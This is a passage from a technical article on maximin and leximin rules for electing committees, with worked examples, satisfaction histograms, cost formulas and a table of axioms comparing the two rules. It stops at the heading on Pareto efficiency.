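# Leximin and maximin rules for electing committees

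## Committee elections and the least-satisfied voter

A committee election, or multi-winner election, fills a fixed number of seats from a larger pool of candidates. Voters elect parliaments, faculty councils and boards of trustees this way, and judges choose the finalists of a competition. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) adds technical uses such as siting public facilities and recommending films. Voting rules for these elections differ in how they compare committees. The utilitarian rule elects the committee with the highest total satisfaction across voters. The maximin rule, often called the egalitarian rule, ranks committees by how well each one serves its least-satisfied voter. The leximin rule refines maximin by comparing tied committees on their second-least-satisfied voter, then on the third if they are still tied, and so on.

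### Ballots

An approval ballot is the set of candidates, of any number, that a voter marks as acceptable, while a ranked ballot lists all the candidates from most to least preferred. Approval ballots require less of voters, but Lackner and Skowron point out two limits. Voters cannot express that two candidates would work well together or should never serve together. Leaving a candidate unmarked can also mean either that the voter opposes the candidate or has no view.

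Organisers set the committee size, k, before the vote. A rule takes the ballots and k and returns one or more committees of exactly k candidates. If it returns several, they are co-winners, and a lottery or a fixed order has to decide between them.

### From ballots to satisfaction scores

A satisfaction score measures how well a committee serves one voter. With approval ballots, it is usually the number of committee members the voter approves, so someone who approves four candidates and sees two of them elected has a score of 2. Scores based on rankings need a separate definition.

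Committee rules that use rankings usually convert them into Borda points. A candidate earns one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it on that voter's ballot, so in a field of seven the top candidate earns 6 and the bottom one 0. One way to score a committee is to add up the points of all its members, which suits a shortlist where every name matters to the voter. Another is to count only the member whom the voter ranks highest, treating that member as the voter's representative. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed a rule of this second kind in 1983. It suits bodies that need a spread of views, such as a university senate.

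### The utilitarian and maximin rules

Each voter i has a satisfaction score s(i, W) under committee W. The utilitarian rule elects the committees W that maximise the sum of s(i, W) over all voters, while the maximin rule elects those that maximise the minimum.

With approval scores, the utilitarian rule elects the k candidates with the most approvals, because counting approved members voter by voter gives the same total as counting approvals member by member. With summed Borda points, it likewise elects the k candidates with the highest totals. Under maximin, candidates cannot be scored separately, because the value of adding a candidate depends on which voter the other members leave worst off.

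*Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules* (Aziz, Faliszewski, Grofman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with an election that has eight voters, seven candidates and two seats.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, b, f, a, e, g, c |
| 2 | d, b, a, c, e, g, f |
| 3 | d, b, a, f, e, c, g |
| 4 | f, b, e, c, a, g, d |
| 5, 6 and 7 | e, c, f, d, a, b, g |
| 8 | f, c, e, d, a, b, g |

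The winners depend on the rule and on the way of scoring:

| Satisfaction score | Utilitarian winner | Maximin winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points of the best-ranked member | {d, e}: total 44, lowest 4 | {b, c}: total 40, lowest 5 |
| Borda points of both members | {e, f}: total 63, lowest 2 | {d, f}: total 61, lowest 6 |
| Number of members in the voter's top two | {b, c}: total 8, lowest 1 | {b, c}: total 8, lowest 1 |

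In the middle row, the utilitarian committee {e, f} is a poor result for voter 2, who ranks e fifth and f last. Replacing e with d lowers the total score by two points out of 63 and raises the lowest score from 2 to 6. In the last row, both rules choose the same committee.

### The running election

Maximin sometimes requires a larger sacrifice, as in the following election. It is adapted from an example in Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, in which voters settle four separate issues. Here, 100 voters fill four seats on one committee from 12 candidates, who belong to three parties of four.

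| Voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 66 | all four of party A |
| 33 | all four of party B |
| 1 | all four of party C |

Each A candidate has 66 approvals, each B candidate 33 and each C candidate 1, so with k = 4 the utilitarian rule elects the four A candidates. Total satisfaction is 4 × 66 = 264, and the other 34 voters each have a score of 0.

Under maximin the lowest score cannot go above 1, because giving every voter two approved members would take six seats. Every committee with at least one member from each party reaches 1, so all of these committees are co-winners. The highest total satisfaction among them is 2 × 66 + 33 + 1 = 166, which is 98 points below the highest total any committee can reach. One seat goes to a candidate whom only one voter supports.

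Whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends on what the committee is for. Lackner and Skowron discuss a similar election with three seats, in which 66 voters approve {a, b, c}, 33 approve {d} and one approves {e}. The committee {a, b, c} contains the candidates with the most approvals, {a, d, e} gives every voter one approved candidate, and {a, b, d} gives the majority, about two-thirds of the voters, two of the three seats. They consider all three committees sensible.

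### Maximin rules for committees

Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007) proposed an early maximin-style rule for committees, the minimax procedure, in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*. It uses distances instead of scores. The Hamming distance between an approval ballot and a committee is the number of approved candidates who are not elected plus the number of elected candidates whom the voter did not approve. In its plain form, which later authors call minimax approval voting, the rule elects the committee that minimizes the largest distance to any ballot.

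If a voter approves p candidates and s of them win seats, then p − s approved candidates are not elected and k − s members lack the voter's approval, so the distance is p + k − 2s. When all voters approve the same number of candidates, the committees with the smallest maximum distance are therefore those with the highest minimum score. In the running election every distance is 8 − 2s, so minimax approval voting elects exactly the maximin committees.

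Minimax approval voting and maximin on satisfaction scores can elect different committees when voters approve different numbers of candidates. In an example from Lackner and Skowron with one seat, 99 voters approve only a, and one voter approves a, b and c. Whichever candidate wins, the largest Hamming distance between a ballot and the committee is 2, so minimax approval voting produces a three-way tie even though every voter approves a. Maximin on satisfaction scores elects a alone. The Hamming distance counts electing an unapproved candidate as heavily as leaving out an approved one, which makes sense only if voters oppose the candidates they leave unmarked.

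Brams and colleagues recommended a weighted form instead of the plain one. It multiplies each distance by a proximity weight, which is the number of voters who cast that ballot divided by the sum of its distances to all the ballots cast. This gives more influence to popular ballots that lie close to others and less to outliers. In the running election, any two different ballots are at distance 8, so the weights are 66/(34 × 8) ≈ 0.243 for the A voters, 33/(67 × 8) ≈ 0.062 for the B voters and 1/(99 × 8) ≈ 0.001 for the C voter. Four A candidates leave the B voters at a weighted distance of about 0.493. Three A candidates and one B candidate reduce the largest weighted distance to about 0.485, now for the A voters, and no other committee of four does better. The C voter gets no candidate. With these weights the procedure is no longer strictly a maximin rule, since it protects sizeable minorities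 but not a lone dissenter.

Brams and colleagues tested the weighted procedure on ballots from the Game Theory Society's 2003 council election, in which 161 members voted by approval to fill 12 seats from 24 candidates. The society seated the 12 candidates with the most approvals. The minimax procedure would have replaced four of them, and one of the replacements had the fewest approvals of all 24 candidates. Brams and colleagues defend this result by arguing that leaving that candidate out would have put some voters further from the council. They add that the choice between the procedures depends on how much one values the philosopher John Rawls's criterion of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

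For ranked ballots, Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann introduced an egalitarian version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule in 2013. It gives each voter the Borda points of their best-ranked committee member and maximises the lowest of these scores, as in the first row of the table of winners above. Aziz and colleagues then extended this approach to any committee scoring rule by replacing the sum of voters' scores with the minimum. A committee scoring rule scores a committee on each ballot by the positions its members hold there, and never lowers the score when those positions improve.

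Aziz and colleagues are motivated by diversity. Suppose that 60% of voters rank the candidates a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them b, a, c, and 10% rank them c, a, b. All voters place a and b next to each other, so the two are nearly copies, while c represents something different. For a two-seat advisory board that should bring in a range of opinion, {a, c} seems a better choice than {a, b}. But Aziz and colleagues report that the utilitarian Chamberlin–Courant rule elects {a, b}.

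The sum of scores favours {a, b} only when there are few candidates. With m candidates, each c supporter loses m − 2 points under {a, b} compared with electing their favourite, and each b supporter loses one point under {a, c}. With c supporters at 10% of the electorate and b supporters at 30%, {a, b} wins only if 10 × (m − 2) is less than 30, which requires fewer than five candidates, but the example is supposed to have many. The argument still works if the minority is smaller. With 12 candidates, c supporters at 2% and b supporters still at 30%, the loss is 2 × 10 = 20 from {a, b} and 30 from {a, c}, so the sum favours {a, b}. The egalitarian version ranks {a, c} above {a, b} however few voters back c, because their lowest scores are 10 and 1 respectively, but it cannot separate {a, c} from {b, c}.

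This disregard for numbers is also the family's main weakness, as Aziz and colleagues acknowledge. One voter has as much power as a large bloc with identical preferences, so a single outlier or manipulator can seriously harm the outcome. When the committee is too small to give every camp something, the rules do not distinguish large camps from small ones. If the running election had two seats instead of four, every committee would leave some voter with a score of 0, so all 66 pairs would tie, including a pair of C candidates. Aziz and colleagues mention leximin as one remedy.

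Ties were less of a problem in their simulations than one might expect. They generated 10,000 elections from each of three spatial models, with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred nearby candidates. Four of the five egalitarian rules gave meaningful results. The fifth gives a voter a point only for electing their first choice, so its lowest score is 0 whenever voters have more different first choices than there are seats. They caution that their elections contained no true outliers, the case where maximin is most vulnerable.

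### Sequences of committees

Several results about maximin and leximin concern a more general setting, in which voters jointly elect a sequence of committees, one for each level, such as a role, a date or an agenda item. Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2025), in *Properties of Egalitarian Sequences of Committees*, give each level its own candidates and number of seats, and let each voter assign a non-negative whole number of points to every candidate at every level. A voter's satisfaction is the total number of points they gave to elected candidates across all levels, and the maximin rule makes the lowest satisfaction as high as possible. A good result at one level can therefore make up for a bad one at another. Deltl, Fluschnik and Bredereck (2023), in *Algorithmics of Egalitarian versus Equitable Sequences of Committees*, illustrate this with six people planning a weekend with two activities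 a day, where each person names one favourite per day. No pair of activities includes everyone's favourite on either day, but dancing and sightseeing on the first day and a museum and a hike on the second give everyone at least one favourite. A sequence with a single level is an ordinary committee election, and a sequence with one seat per level is the kind of multi-issue vote that Lackner and colleagues study.

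## How leximin ranks committees, and when its winners differ

Maximin ranks committees only by their lowest voter score, so it ties any two committees with the same lowest score, even if the other voters' scores differ. Böhm and colleagues illustrate the problem with four friends who choose a breakfast, a lunch and a dinner for one day. Each meal has two options, and each friend can give up to three points per meal. Ben likes neither breakfast, Fina has to leave before dinner, and Dora and Eric have identical tastes. The table shows four of the eight possible plans.

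| Plan | Ben | Dora | Eric | Fina | Scores, lowest to highest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0, 3, 8, 8 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 15 |

The utilitarian rule elects plan 1, which gives Fina nothing. Plans 2, 3 and 4 tie for the win under maximin because each has a lowest score of 3, while the four plans not in the table have a lowest score of 2 or less. Leximin then compares the second-lowest scores, which are 3 under plans 2 and 3 but 4 under plan 4, and elects plan 4.

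### Comparing sorted scores

For each committee W, leximin lists the voters' scores from lowest to highest as s_1 ≤ s_2 ≤ ... ≤ s_n, where n is the number of voters. W ranks above another committee W′ if W has the higher score at the first position where their lists differ. Leximin elects every committee that has no other committee ranked above it. Lackner and colleagues define leximin this way for votes on several issues, and the same definition applies to electing a single committee.

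Leximin ranks two plans by the first position where their scores differ, regardless of the size of that difference or any later scores. Plan 2 gives Dora and Eric more than plan 4 does, but those scores don't count because the plans already differ at the second position.

Leximin compares the worst-off voter under one committee with the worst-off voter under the other, whoever they are. Fina is the worst-off friend under plan 1, while Ben and Fina share last place under plan 2. Two committees with the same sorted list of scores tie, even if different voters hold the low scores.

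Two committees can also be compared by crossing out voters. If the lowest scores under the two committees differ, the committee with the higher one wins. If they are equal, one voter with that score is crossed out on each side, and the comparison repeats with the remaining voters. For plans 2 and 4, crossing out one score of 3 on each side leaves 3, 5, 5 and 4, 4, 4, so plan 4 wins. Frisch, Hnich and colleagues (2009), in *Filtering Algorithms for the Multiset Ordering Constraint*, define an ordering in this way for constraint programming, a method of solving problems by stating conditions that a solution must meet. Their ordering starts from the highest values, so leximin uses it with the scale reversed. They also describe why people in that field stopped judging a solution only by its worst-met condition, which lets one badly met condition "drown" many that are met well.

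### Counting voters at each score

Counting how many voters have each score gives the same ranking. The satisfaction histogram of a committee is the list (h_0, h_1, ..., h_Z), where h_i is the number of voters with score i and Z is the highest score a voter could have. With approval scores and k seats, Z is at most k. Leximin first selects the committees with the fewest voters at score 0. Among those, it keeps the ones with the fewest voters at score 1, and so on up the scores.

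Comparing histograms always gives the same answer as comparing sorted lists. Suppose that the histograms of W and W′ first differ at score i, and that W has fewer voters there. Both sorted lists begin with the same scores below i, followed by a run of voters with score i, which is shorter for W. Both lists have n entries, so they first differ at the position just after W's run, where W has a score above i and W′ still has a score of i. If the histograms are identical, so are the sorted lists. Frisch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any collections of whole numbers.

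The running election, with 66 A voters, 33 B voters and one C voter, has 495 possible committees of four. The table groups some of them by how many members come from each party, so AABC stands for two A candidates, one B and one C.

| Committee | Number of such committees | Voters at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | 96 | 0 | 34 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 166 |
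| ABBC | 96 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 133 |
| ABCC | 96 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| AABB | 36 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 198 |
| AAAB | 16 | 1 | 33 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 231 |
| AAAA | 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 264 |
| CCCC | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The rows run from best to worst under leximin. The top three rows contain every committee with a lowest score of 1, and maximin ties all 288 of them. None of these committees gives any voter a score of 0, so leximin compares how many voters score 1, which is 34, 67 and 99 in the three rows. The 96 AABC committees win because they have the fewest. In the sorted lists of scores, AABC and ABBC first differ at position 35, where the score is 2 under AABC and 1 under ABBC.

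In the original multi-issue version by Lackner and colleagues, 36 of the 81 possible outcomes include all three options, and these tie for the win under maximin. Only the 12 that choose option a twice win under leximin. Lackner and colleagues call one of the maximin winners, in which the single supporter of option c gets two of the four issues, "rather questionable".

Leximin elects a committee whose sorted list of scores is lexicographically largest, which means its histogram is lexicographically smallest. Böhm and colleagues write that their leximin rule "maximizes lexicographically" the histogram, but their formula correctly minimises it. The larger of two histograms has more voters at the lowest score where they differ, which makes its committee worse under leximin. In the running election, maximising the histogram would elect CCCC, the committee that leaves 99 of the 100 voters with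 nothing.

Cumulative counts avoid the confusion. The documentation of abcvoting, a Python library of approval-based committee rules, describes lexicographic Chamberlin–Courant, which elects the committees that give the most voters at least one approved member, then among these the ones that give the most voters at least two, and so on up to k. The documentation calls this rule an analogue of leximin. For approval scores the two are the same, because the number of voters with at least one approved member is n − h_0, the number with at least two is n − h_0 − h_1, and so on. At the first score where two histograms differ, the committee with fewer voters at that score has more voters above it. The numbers of voters with at least one and at least two approved members are 100 and 66 for AABC, 100 and 33 for ABBC, and 100 and 1 for ABCC. Larger counts are better. The first step alone maximises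 coverage, the number of voters who approve at least one member.

### Other committee sizes

With only two seats, all 66 committees tie under maximin, but leximin separates them:

| Committee | Number of such committees | Voters at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 16 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| AC | 16 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| AA | 6 | 34 | 0 | 66 | 132 |
| BC | 16 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
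| BB | 6 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| CC | 6 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Leximin elects one A and one B candidate and leaves out the lone C voter.

The next table shows what happens as the committee grows from one seat to six.

| Seats | Possible committees | Maximin co-winners | Leximin co-winners | Leximin committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 16 | AB |
| 3 | 220 | 64 | 64 | ABC |
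| 4 | 495 | 288 | 96 | AABC |
| 5 | 792 | 624 | 144 | AABBC |
| 6 | 924 | 216 | 216 | AABBCC |

The two rules agree at three and six seats, where the seats divide equally among the parties. At the other sizes, some seats are left over after an equal division. Leximin gives them to the parties with the most voters, whereas maximin allows any party to receive them.

Party size therefore determines only the order in which parties receive seats. With six seats, the single C voter has two representatives, the same as the 66 A voters. In every committee in the table, party A has at most one more seat than party C. Leximin does not suit an organiser who wants seats to follow the number of voters, even though it counts voters.

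### Leximin as a single number

Böhm and colleagues also express leximin as a cost that the best committee minimises. Every voter with score i adds (n + 1)^(Z − i) to the cost of the committee, so that

cost(W) = h_0 × (n + 1)^Z + h_1 × (n + 1)^(Z − 1) + ... + h_Z × 1.

In the formula, the histogram's counts are the digits of a number in base n + 1, with h_0 as the leading digit. Every count is a valid digit because no count can exceed n. As with decimal numbers of equal length, the first digit at which two costs differ decides which is larger, so comparing costs amounts to comparing histograms from the lowest score upwards.

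The proof makes this precise. Write N for n + 1, and suppose that the histograms of W and W′ first differ at score j, where W has fewer voters. That difference makes the cost of W′ higher by at least N^(Z − j). At each score above j, W may have more voters than W′, but by at most n. These voters can narrow the gap by at most

n × (N^(Z − j − 1) + ... + N + 1) = n × (N^(Z − j) − 1) / (N − 1) = N^(Z − j) − 1,

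because N − 1 equals n. The cost of W′ therefore exceeds the cost of W by at least 1, whatever happens at the higher scores. If the histograms are identical, so are the costs. The committees with the lowest cost are exactly the leximin winners.

In the two-seat election, n + 1 is 101 and Z is 2, so a voter with score 0 adds a penalty of 10,201, a voter with score 1 adds 101 and a voter with score 2 adds 1. An AB committee has a total penalty of 10,201 + 99 × 101 = 20,200, an AC committee 343,400 and an AA committee 346,900. AA has the highest total satisfaction but also the highest penalty, because it leaves 34 voters with score 0.

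A slightly smaller base is enough. Frisch and colleagues report an earlier scheme for their ordering that uses powers of n, which for leximin means a cost of n^(Z − i) for each voter with score i. It works for two or more voters because both committees have the same number of voters. In the tightest case, W has all n voters at score j + 1, while W′ has one voter at j and the rest at Z. W then costs n × n^(Z − j − 1) = n^(Z − j), and W′ costs n^(Z − j) + n − 1, which is still more. With 100 voters, AB costs 19,900, AC costs 336,700 and AA costs 340,066. Split into pairs of digits, these are 01 99 00, 33 67 00 and 34 00 66, which give the numbers of voters at scores 0, 1 and 2. The costs soon become too large to handle as electorates and committees grow.

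These formulas work only when scores are whole numbers with a known maximum. If scores could be any real number, no formula that assigns each committee a single number could reproduce the leximin ranking.

Like a utilitarian rule, the cost formula for leximin adds up one term per voter, and each term depends only on that voter's own score. Unlike in a utilitarian rule, the terms have to be steeper when there are more voters. Lackner and colleagues make the same point about Thiele rules, which give each voter f(1) points for a first approved member, f(2) for the next and so on, with the same f for every election. Leximin is not a Thiele rule, but setting f(i) = 1/(kn)^(i − 1) reproduces it if the numbers of voters and seats are fixed.

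Maximin cannot be written as such a sum over voters, even for fixed numbers of voters and seats. It ties AABC and ABBC, although 33 more voters have a score of 2 under AABC. A sum could produce that tie only if scores of 1 and 2 contributed equally. It would then also tie a committee that gives everyone 1 with one that gives everyone 2, but maximin ranks the second higher.

### Weights on positions

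Lackner and colleagues use a different single number, an ordered weighted average. Instead of attaching weights to scores, it attaches them to positions in the sorted list. The number for a committee is α_1 × s_1 + α_2 × s_2 + ... + α_n × s_n, and the rule elects the committee with the highest one. The choice of weights determines the rule:

| Rule | Weights, from the lowest score to the highest |
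|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n, ... |
| Maximin | 1, 0, 0, ... |
| Leximin | 1, 1/(kn), 1/(kn)², ... |

Maximin gives all its weight to the lowest score, so changes above that score have no effect. Leximin sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives every position some weight, but the weights fall so steeply that no gain at later positions can make up for a loss at an earlier one.

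The argument resembles the one for costs. If the two lists first differ at position j and W is ahead there, W gains at least 1/(kn)^(j − 1) at that position, since scores are whole numbers. W can lose at most k points at each later position. There are at most n − 1 of these, each with weight at most 1/(kn)^j. The total loss is therefore at most k(n − 1)/(kn)^j, which is (n − 1)/n of the minimum gain, so W has the higher weighted total.

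For the two-seat election the weights are 1, 1/200, 1/40,000 and so on. An AC committee has 33 zeros, so its first non-zero term is 1/200^33. An AA committee has 34 zeros and then a score of 2, so its first non-zero term is 2/200^34, a hundred times smaller. The other 65 A voters, who also have a score of 2, add almost nothing to AA's total, so AC ranks higher.

Besides producing ties, the zeros in maximin's weights allow it to elect a committee even when another would leave some voter better off and nobody worse off. *Line-Up Elections* (2020) studies elections that fill several different positions from one pool of candidates, and tests rules against a list of formal requirements. Most of its counterexamples to the egalitarian rule also rely on these zeros.

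### Every leximin winner is a maximin winner

Every leximin winner is also a maximin winner, as Böhm and colleagues show from their cost formula. If a leximin winner W had a lower minimum score than some other committee W′, their sorted lists would differ at the first position in favour of W′, so W would not be a leximin winner. A maximin winner need not be a leximin winner, since in the running election 288 committees win under maximin and only 96 of them win under leximin.

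The two rules can therefore disagree only when maximin has a tie. In the previous section's election with eight voters and seven candidates, maximin has a single winner under each of the three ways of scoring, so leximin elects the same committees. Any objection to a committee that is maximin's only winner also applies to leximin.

How much leximin adds depends on how often maximin ties. Sivarajan (2016), in *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, argues that ties are almost certain when there are many voters and few possible committees. With a million voters and two seats for ten candidates, there are only 45 committees, and each probably has some voter who approves neither member, so all 45 would tie at a lowest score of 0. The simulations described earlier found fewer problems, but they had far more possible committees, and their scores came mostly from rankings.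 Approval scores make ties more likely because the lowest score can only be a whole number from 0 to k.

Sivarajan gives an example with 1,000 voters, two seats and two pairs of similar candidates, here called L1 and L2, and R1 and R2. Each voter approves exactly two candidates: 500 approve L1 and L2, 350 approve R1 and R2, 100 approve L1 and R1, 20 approve L2 and R1, 20 approve L2 and R2, and 10 approve L1 and R2. Sivarajan uses the minimax procedure, which ties all six committees. Maximin gives the same result here because all ballots have the same size. The table converts the distances into scores and puts the committees in leximin order, which Sivarajan does not do.

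| Committee | Voters at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L2, R1} | 10 | 970 | 20 | 1,010 |
| {L1, R1} | 20 | 880 | 100 | 1,080 |
| {L1, R2} | 20 | 970 | 10 | 990 |
| {L2, R2} | 100 | 880 | 20 | 920 |
| {L1, L2} | 350 | 150 | 500 | 1,150 |
| {R1, R2} | 500 | 150 | 350 | 850 |

Leximin elects {L2, R1}. The next two committees each leave 20 voters without an approved member, and {L1, R1} ranks second because it has 90 fewer voters with a score of 1. The utilitarian rule elects {L1, L2}, which ranks fifth under leximin because it leaves 350 voters without an approved member.

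Sivarajan's own proposal raises each voter's distance from the committee to a power p, adds up the results and elects the committee with the lowest sum. For large p, he observes, this elects the committee with the fewest voters at the maximum distance. If all voters approve k candidates, the rule is the same as leximin once p is large enough. A voter at one distance then outweighs all the voters at smaller distances put together, so committees that tie on the number of voters at the maximum distance are compared on the number at the next distance, and so on. With 1,000 voters and two seats, p = 10 is enough, since 2^10 is 1,024.

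Leximin does not remove every tie. *Settling the Score* (2023), which is about dividing a budget, describes leximin as the standard way to break ties under an egalitarian rule and notes that several outcomes may remain. In the running election, the 96 AABC committees differ only in which candidates of each party win seats, and every voter has the same score under all of them. Voters can also disagree about which tied committee should win. If two voters fill one seat and each approves a different candidate, electing either candidate gives the sorted scores 0, 1. Leximin cannot choose between them, so the organisers still need a lottery or a fixed order.

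### One seat

With one seat and approval ballots, a voter scores 1 if they approve the winner and 0 otherwise. Leximin elects the candidate who leaves the fewest voters at 0, which is the candidate with the most approvals. In this case it is equivalent to approval voting and the utilitarian rule. If 51 voters approve only a and 49 approve only b, leximin elects a, and the 49 score 0.

Maximin, by contrast, elects every candidate who has everyone's approval as co-winners, if there are any. Otherwise every candidate leaves some voter at 0, so all candidates tie, including any whom nobody approves. The second case is far more likely in large elections.

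The result depends on the scores having only two levels. Suppose 60 voters rank three candidates a, b, c from best to worst, 40 rank them c, b, a, and scores are Borda points. Electing a gives 40 voters a score of 0, electing c gives 60 voters a score of 0, and electing b gives every voter a score of 1. Leximin therefore elects b, although a majority ranks a first.

It also depends on using scores rather than distances. The abcvoting library includes a lexicographic version of minimax approval voting, which makes the largest Hamming distance as small as possible, then the second-largest, and so on. When every voter approves the same number of candidates, this rule is the same as leximin. Otherwise, it can overturn approval voting even for a single seat. Suppose ten voters approve only a, and one voter approves b, c, d and e. Electing a puts that one voter at distance 5, because four approved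 candidates lose and an unapproved one wins. Electing b puts the same voter at distance 3 and the other ten at distance 2. The lexicographic minimax rule therefore ties b, c, d and e and rejects a, while leximin on approval scores elects a.

### Counting without trading

Leximin compares the number of voters at each score, starting from the lowest, and gains at higher scores never make up for a loss at a lower one. If two committees leave the same number of voters at score 0, the one that leaves fewer at score 1 wins, even if the difference is one voter and the other committee would give thousands of voters several more approved members. Maximin compares only the lowest score, regardless of how many voters have it.

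The meal plans already show that leximin does not trade off one person's gain against others' losses. It ranks plan 4 above plan 2, although plan 4 gives Ben one more point and takes one each from Dora and Eric. The contrast is sharper in the two-seat running election, where leximin ranks AC above AA. Replacing one A candidate with a C candidate raises the C voter from 0 to 1 and lowers the 66 A voters from 2 to 1, while the 33 B voters get 0 either way. Leximin would still rank AC higher if there were 66 million A voters.

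Another of Sivarajan's examples also has 1,000 voters and two seats. In it, 998 voters approve L1 and L2, one approves L1 and R2, and one approves R1 and R2. Sivarajan gives {L1, R2} as the minimax winner and objects that L2 loses despite 998 approvals. But {L1, R1} and {L2, R2} also give every voter at least one approved member, so maximin has three co-winners. Leximin chooses {L1, R2} because it is the only one of the three that gives any voter two approved members.

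Compared with {L1, L2}, the committee {L1, R2} gives two voters one more approved member each and the other 998 voters one fewer, so total satisfaction drops from 1,997 to 1,001. If the voter who approves R1 and R2 did not vote, {L1, L2} would leave nobody at 0 and only one voter at 1, and leximin would elect it. A single outlier can therefore change the leximin winner when some committee gives every voter, including the outlier, at least one approved member.

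## Which formal properties each rule satisfies

Voting theorists compare rules by formal properties, often called axioms. An axiom is a condition that a rule must meet in every possible election, so one counterexample shows that a rule fails it.

| Property | What it requires | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and neutrality | The names of voters and candidates make no difference | yes | yes |
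| Safe concatenation | Deciding several levels together does not hurt the worst-off voter | yes | yes |
| Safe union | Pooling two groups and their seats does not hurt the worst-off voter | yes | yes |
| Sub-consistency | A committee that two groups both elect also wins when they vote together | yes | yes |
| Consistency | In that case, no other committee wins | no | yes |
| Strong Pareto efficiency | No winner is dominated by another committee | no | yes |
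| Independent groups | Groups with separate interests get the results they would get alone | no | yes |
| Independence of cloning voters | Extra copies of a ballot change nothing | yes | no |
| Candidate monotonicity | A winning candidate who gains support still belongs to some winning committee | yes | yes |
| Noncrossing monotonicity | A winning committee still wins when one of its members gains support | no | no |
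| Independence of losers | A winning committee still wins when voters withdraw approval from non-members | yes | yes |
| Fixed majority | A majority that agrees on the whole committee gets it | no | no |
| Committee-enlargement monotonicity | An extra seat adds a member and removes none | no | no |
| Choice set convexity | Members on whom two winning committees differ are interchangeable | no | no |
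| Continuity | A large enough group prevails over a fixed number of other voters | no | no |

Böhm and colleagues determine whether each rule satisfies safe concatenation, safe union, sub-consistency, Pareto efficiency and independent groups for committee sequences. Aziz and colleagues study cloning voters, majorities, monotonicity and larger committees for maximin with ranked ballots, but do not test leximin. Lackner and Skowron's book compares 13 approval rules on similar properties, but leximin is not one of them. No published result seems to cover leximin on the remaining properties, but short proofs and small examples settle those cases.

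Both rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality because they depend only on the scores, and swapping the names of voters or candidates leaves the sorted list of scores unchanged. No neutral rule can always name a single winner. The book illustrates this with a one-seat election in which every voter approves a and b, so a rule that treats the two candidates alike has to return both.

### Merging two elections

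Suppose two friends are planning a weekend with one activity a day, either a hike or a museum visit. One always wants the hike and the other always wants the museum. If they vote on each day separately, either option leaves one of them with a score of 0, so the options tie and a lottery may pick the hike on both days. If they vote on the whole weekend at once, maximin and leximin both choose one hike and one museum visit.

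Safe concatenation guarantees that combining two elections never leaves the worst-off voter worse off than holding them separately. Take two elections with the same voters and different levels, and let X and Y be winning sequences of the two. The joint election must have a winning sequence whose lowest score is at least as high as the lowest score under X followed by Y. Maximin satisfies this because X followed by Y is a possible outcome of the joint election, and maximin elects the sequences whose lowest score is highest. Leximin satisfies it because its winners are also maximin winners.

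Safe union is the corresponding guarantee for two separate groups of voters, who pool their seats at each level as well as their ballots. The proof is the same, since the joint electorate could elect both groups' committees. If those committees share a member, a seat is left over, and filling it cannot lower anyone's score. The utilitarian rule violates safe union. Suppose ten voters approve a and b, one voter approves c, and each group fills one seat. Separately, the ten elect a or b and the lone voter elects c. When the groups combine and fill two seats, the utilitarian rule elects {a, b}, and the lone voter's score drops from 1 to 0. Maximin and leximin elect c along with a or b.

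Sub-consistency applies when two groups vote on the same candidates and the number of seats stays the same after they merge. The worst-off voter may then lose out because more people share the same seats, so the property requires only that every committee that wins in both groups also wins in the joint election.

For maximin, suppose that W wins in both groups, with a lowest score of p in one and q in the other. No other committee has a lowest score above p in the first group or above q in the second, so none can beat the smaller of p and q in the joint election. For leximin, the joint histogram is the sum of the two groups' histograms. If W is at least as good as W′ in both groups, then W has fewer voters in total at the first score where the histograms differ in either group. W therefore ranks above W′, or ties with it if the histograms match in both groups. Böhm and colleagues also test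 two other ways of breaking maximin's ties, and both fail sub-consistency.

Consistency, also called reinforcement, is stronger. If any committees win in both groups, exactly those committees must win the joint election (Dong and Lederer, 2023, *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules*). Leximin satisfies this because, if W wins in both groups, a committee that loses to W in one group and does no better in the other has a worse joint histogram.

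Maximin fails. Suppose two voters fill two seats from candidates a, b and c. Voter 1 approves a, and voter 2 approves a and b.

| Committee | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Maximin winner for voter 1 alone | For voter 2 alone | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, c} | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| {b, c} | 0 | 1 | no | no | no |

Only {a, b} wins in both one-voter elections, so it should be the only winner when the two are combined. Under maximin, {a, c} also wins. Voter 2 scores {a, b} at 2 and {a, c} at 1, but voter 1 scores both at 1, so the lowest score is 1 for either committee. Leximin elects only {a, b} because it breaks this tie by comparing the next-lowest scores.

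*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) defines consistency for rules that rank all committees. If two separate groups of voters both rank committee W at least as high as W′, the combined electorate must do the same. If one of the groups also ranks W strictly higher, so must the combined electorate. Maximin satisfies the first condition but not the second, and leximin satisfies both.

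### Pareto efficiency

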